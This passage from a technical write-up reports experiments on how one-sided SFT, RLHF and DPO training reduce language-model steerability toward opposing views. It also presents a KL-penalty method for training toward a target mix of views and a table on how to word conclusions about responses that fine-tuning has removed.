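The recognition score of 11 per cent is worse than chance, since a model choosing at random would get both poles right on 25 per cent of questions. This suggests that the model often picked the trained pole's action whatever the prompt asked, not that it had lost the ability to tell the actions apart. Its free-form answers also support this interpretation. After 1,314 updates, steerability on the multiple-choice questions was 0.7 per cent, but when told to argue for the opposite pole in its own words, the model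 still scored 4.89, on the requested side of neutral, compared with 6.28 before training. Steering therefore declined later and less in free-form answers, and a multiple-choice test alone would have exaggerated the loss.

Training pressure, set here by the KL penalty, also mattered in RLHF and DPO. Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this penalty, so the values below are $1/\beta$. In RLHF, the final default matched the trained pole on 52 per cent of questions with a penalty of 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 92 per cent at 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster with weaker penalties. In DPO, the default moved almost completely to the trained pole at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a penalty of 2 and fell below 25 per cent at 0.05. The DPO models trained with a strong penalty show that a model can have a one-sided default and still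 have good steerability.

The free-form results for RLHF did not follow this pattern. The loss of steerability depended on the length of training, and the models with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer (5.38) than those with a penalty of 0.1 (4.31). The multiple-choice results for RLHF are also less reliable, because the models often assigned little of their total probability to the two answer letters. With a penalty of 0.1, the two letters together received only 13 per cent.

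A second experiment used Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. The close link between the two measures may therefore hold only for the cultural-value questions.

The training was deliberately one-sided and used only multiple-choice questions, with one run per setting. Commercial assistants are trained on many objectives at once, so these percentages do not estimate how much steerability those assistants have lost. The experiment does show that training can reduce steerability and that testing only default answers would miss the loss.

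### Training towards a stated mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that lets developers decide how often each view should appear. Let $p$ be the shares of the model's responses that express each view, and $q$ the shares that the developer wants. The method adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

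At the optimum, the share of view $s$ is a weighted compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its target share:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

Suppose ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce two views in a 98/2 split, and the target is 60/40. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the optimal split is 90/10, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is 67/33. Responses that express the same view keep the relative probabilities they would have under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still favour the better-written ones.

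One language-model judge decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates each sampled response on a seven-point scale. The training algorithm pools the ratings from all the relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, in which case someone who repeated a single question would still see only one view.

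Two preliminary runs rewarded one pole of one dimension while setting a target for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. On the rewarded dimension, the default still moved towards the rewarded pole, from 43 to 97 per cent and from 82 to 91 per cent. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability to future work.

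### How to word the conclusion

Showing that training removed something requires the earlier checkpoint's result on the same test. The table covers the case where a response was common before fine-tuning and is now missing from a small ordinary sample.

| Further result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| The response appears in a large sample | "Training made this response rarer", with both rates and the number of samples |
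| A higher temperature restores the earlier shares, and quality holds | "Most of the change was sharpening" |
| A higher temperature brings the response back only with incoherent text | "Temperature did not usefully recover this response" |
| The response appears when the prompt asks for a list | "The model can still produce this response, but rarely gives it as a single answer" |
| The model adopts the view when told to, in multiple choice and in its own words | "The default moved, and the model remains steerable" |
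| The model adopts the view in its own words but not in multiple choice | "Steerability fell in the multiple-choice format" |
| Steering fails until a little further training restores it | "Prompts no longer obtained this view, but brief training recovered it" |
| The earlier checkpoint passes every test and the fine-tuned model fails them all | "We could not obtain this response with these prompts, settings and numbers of samples" |
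| Neither checkpoint produces the response in the further tests | "These tests cannot show whether fine-tuning made the response unobtainable" |
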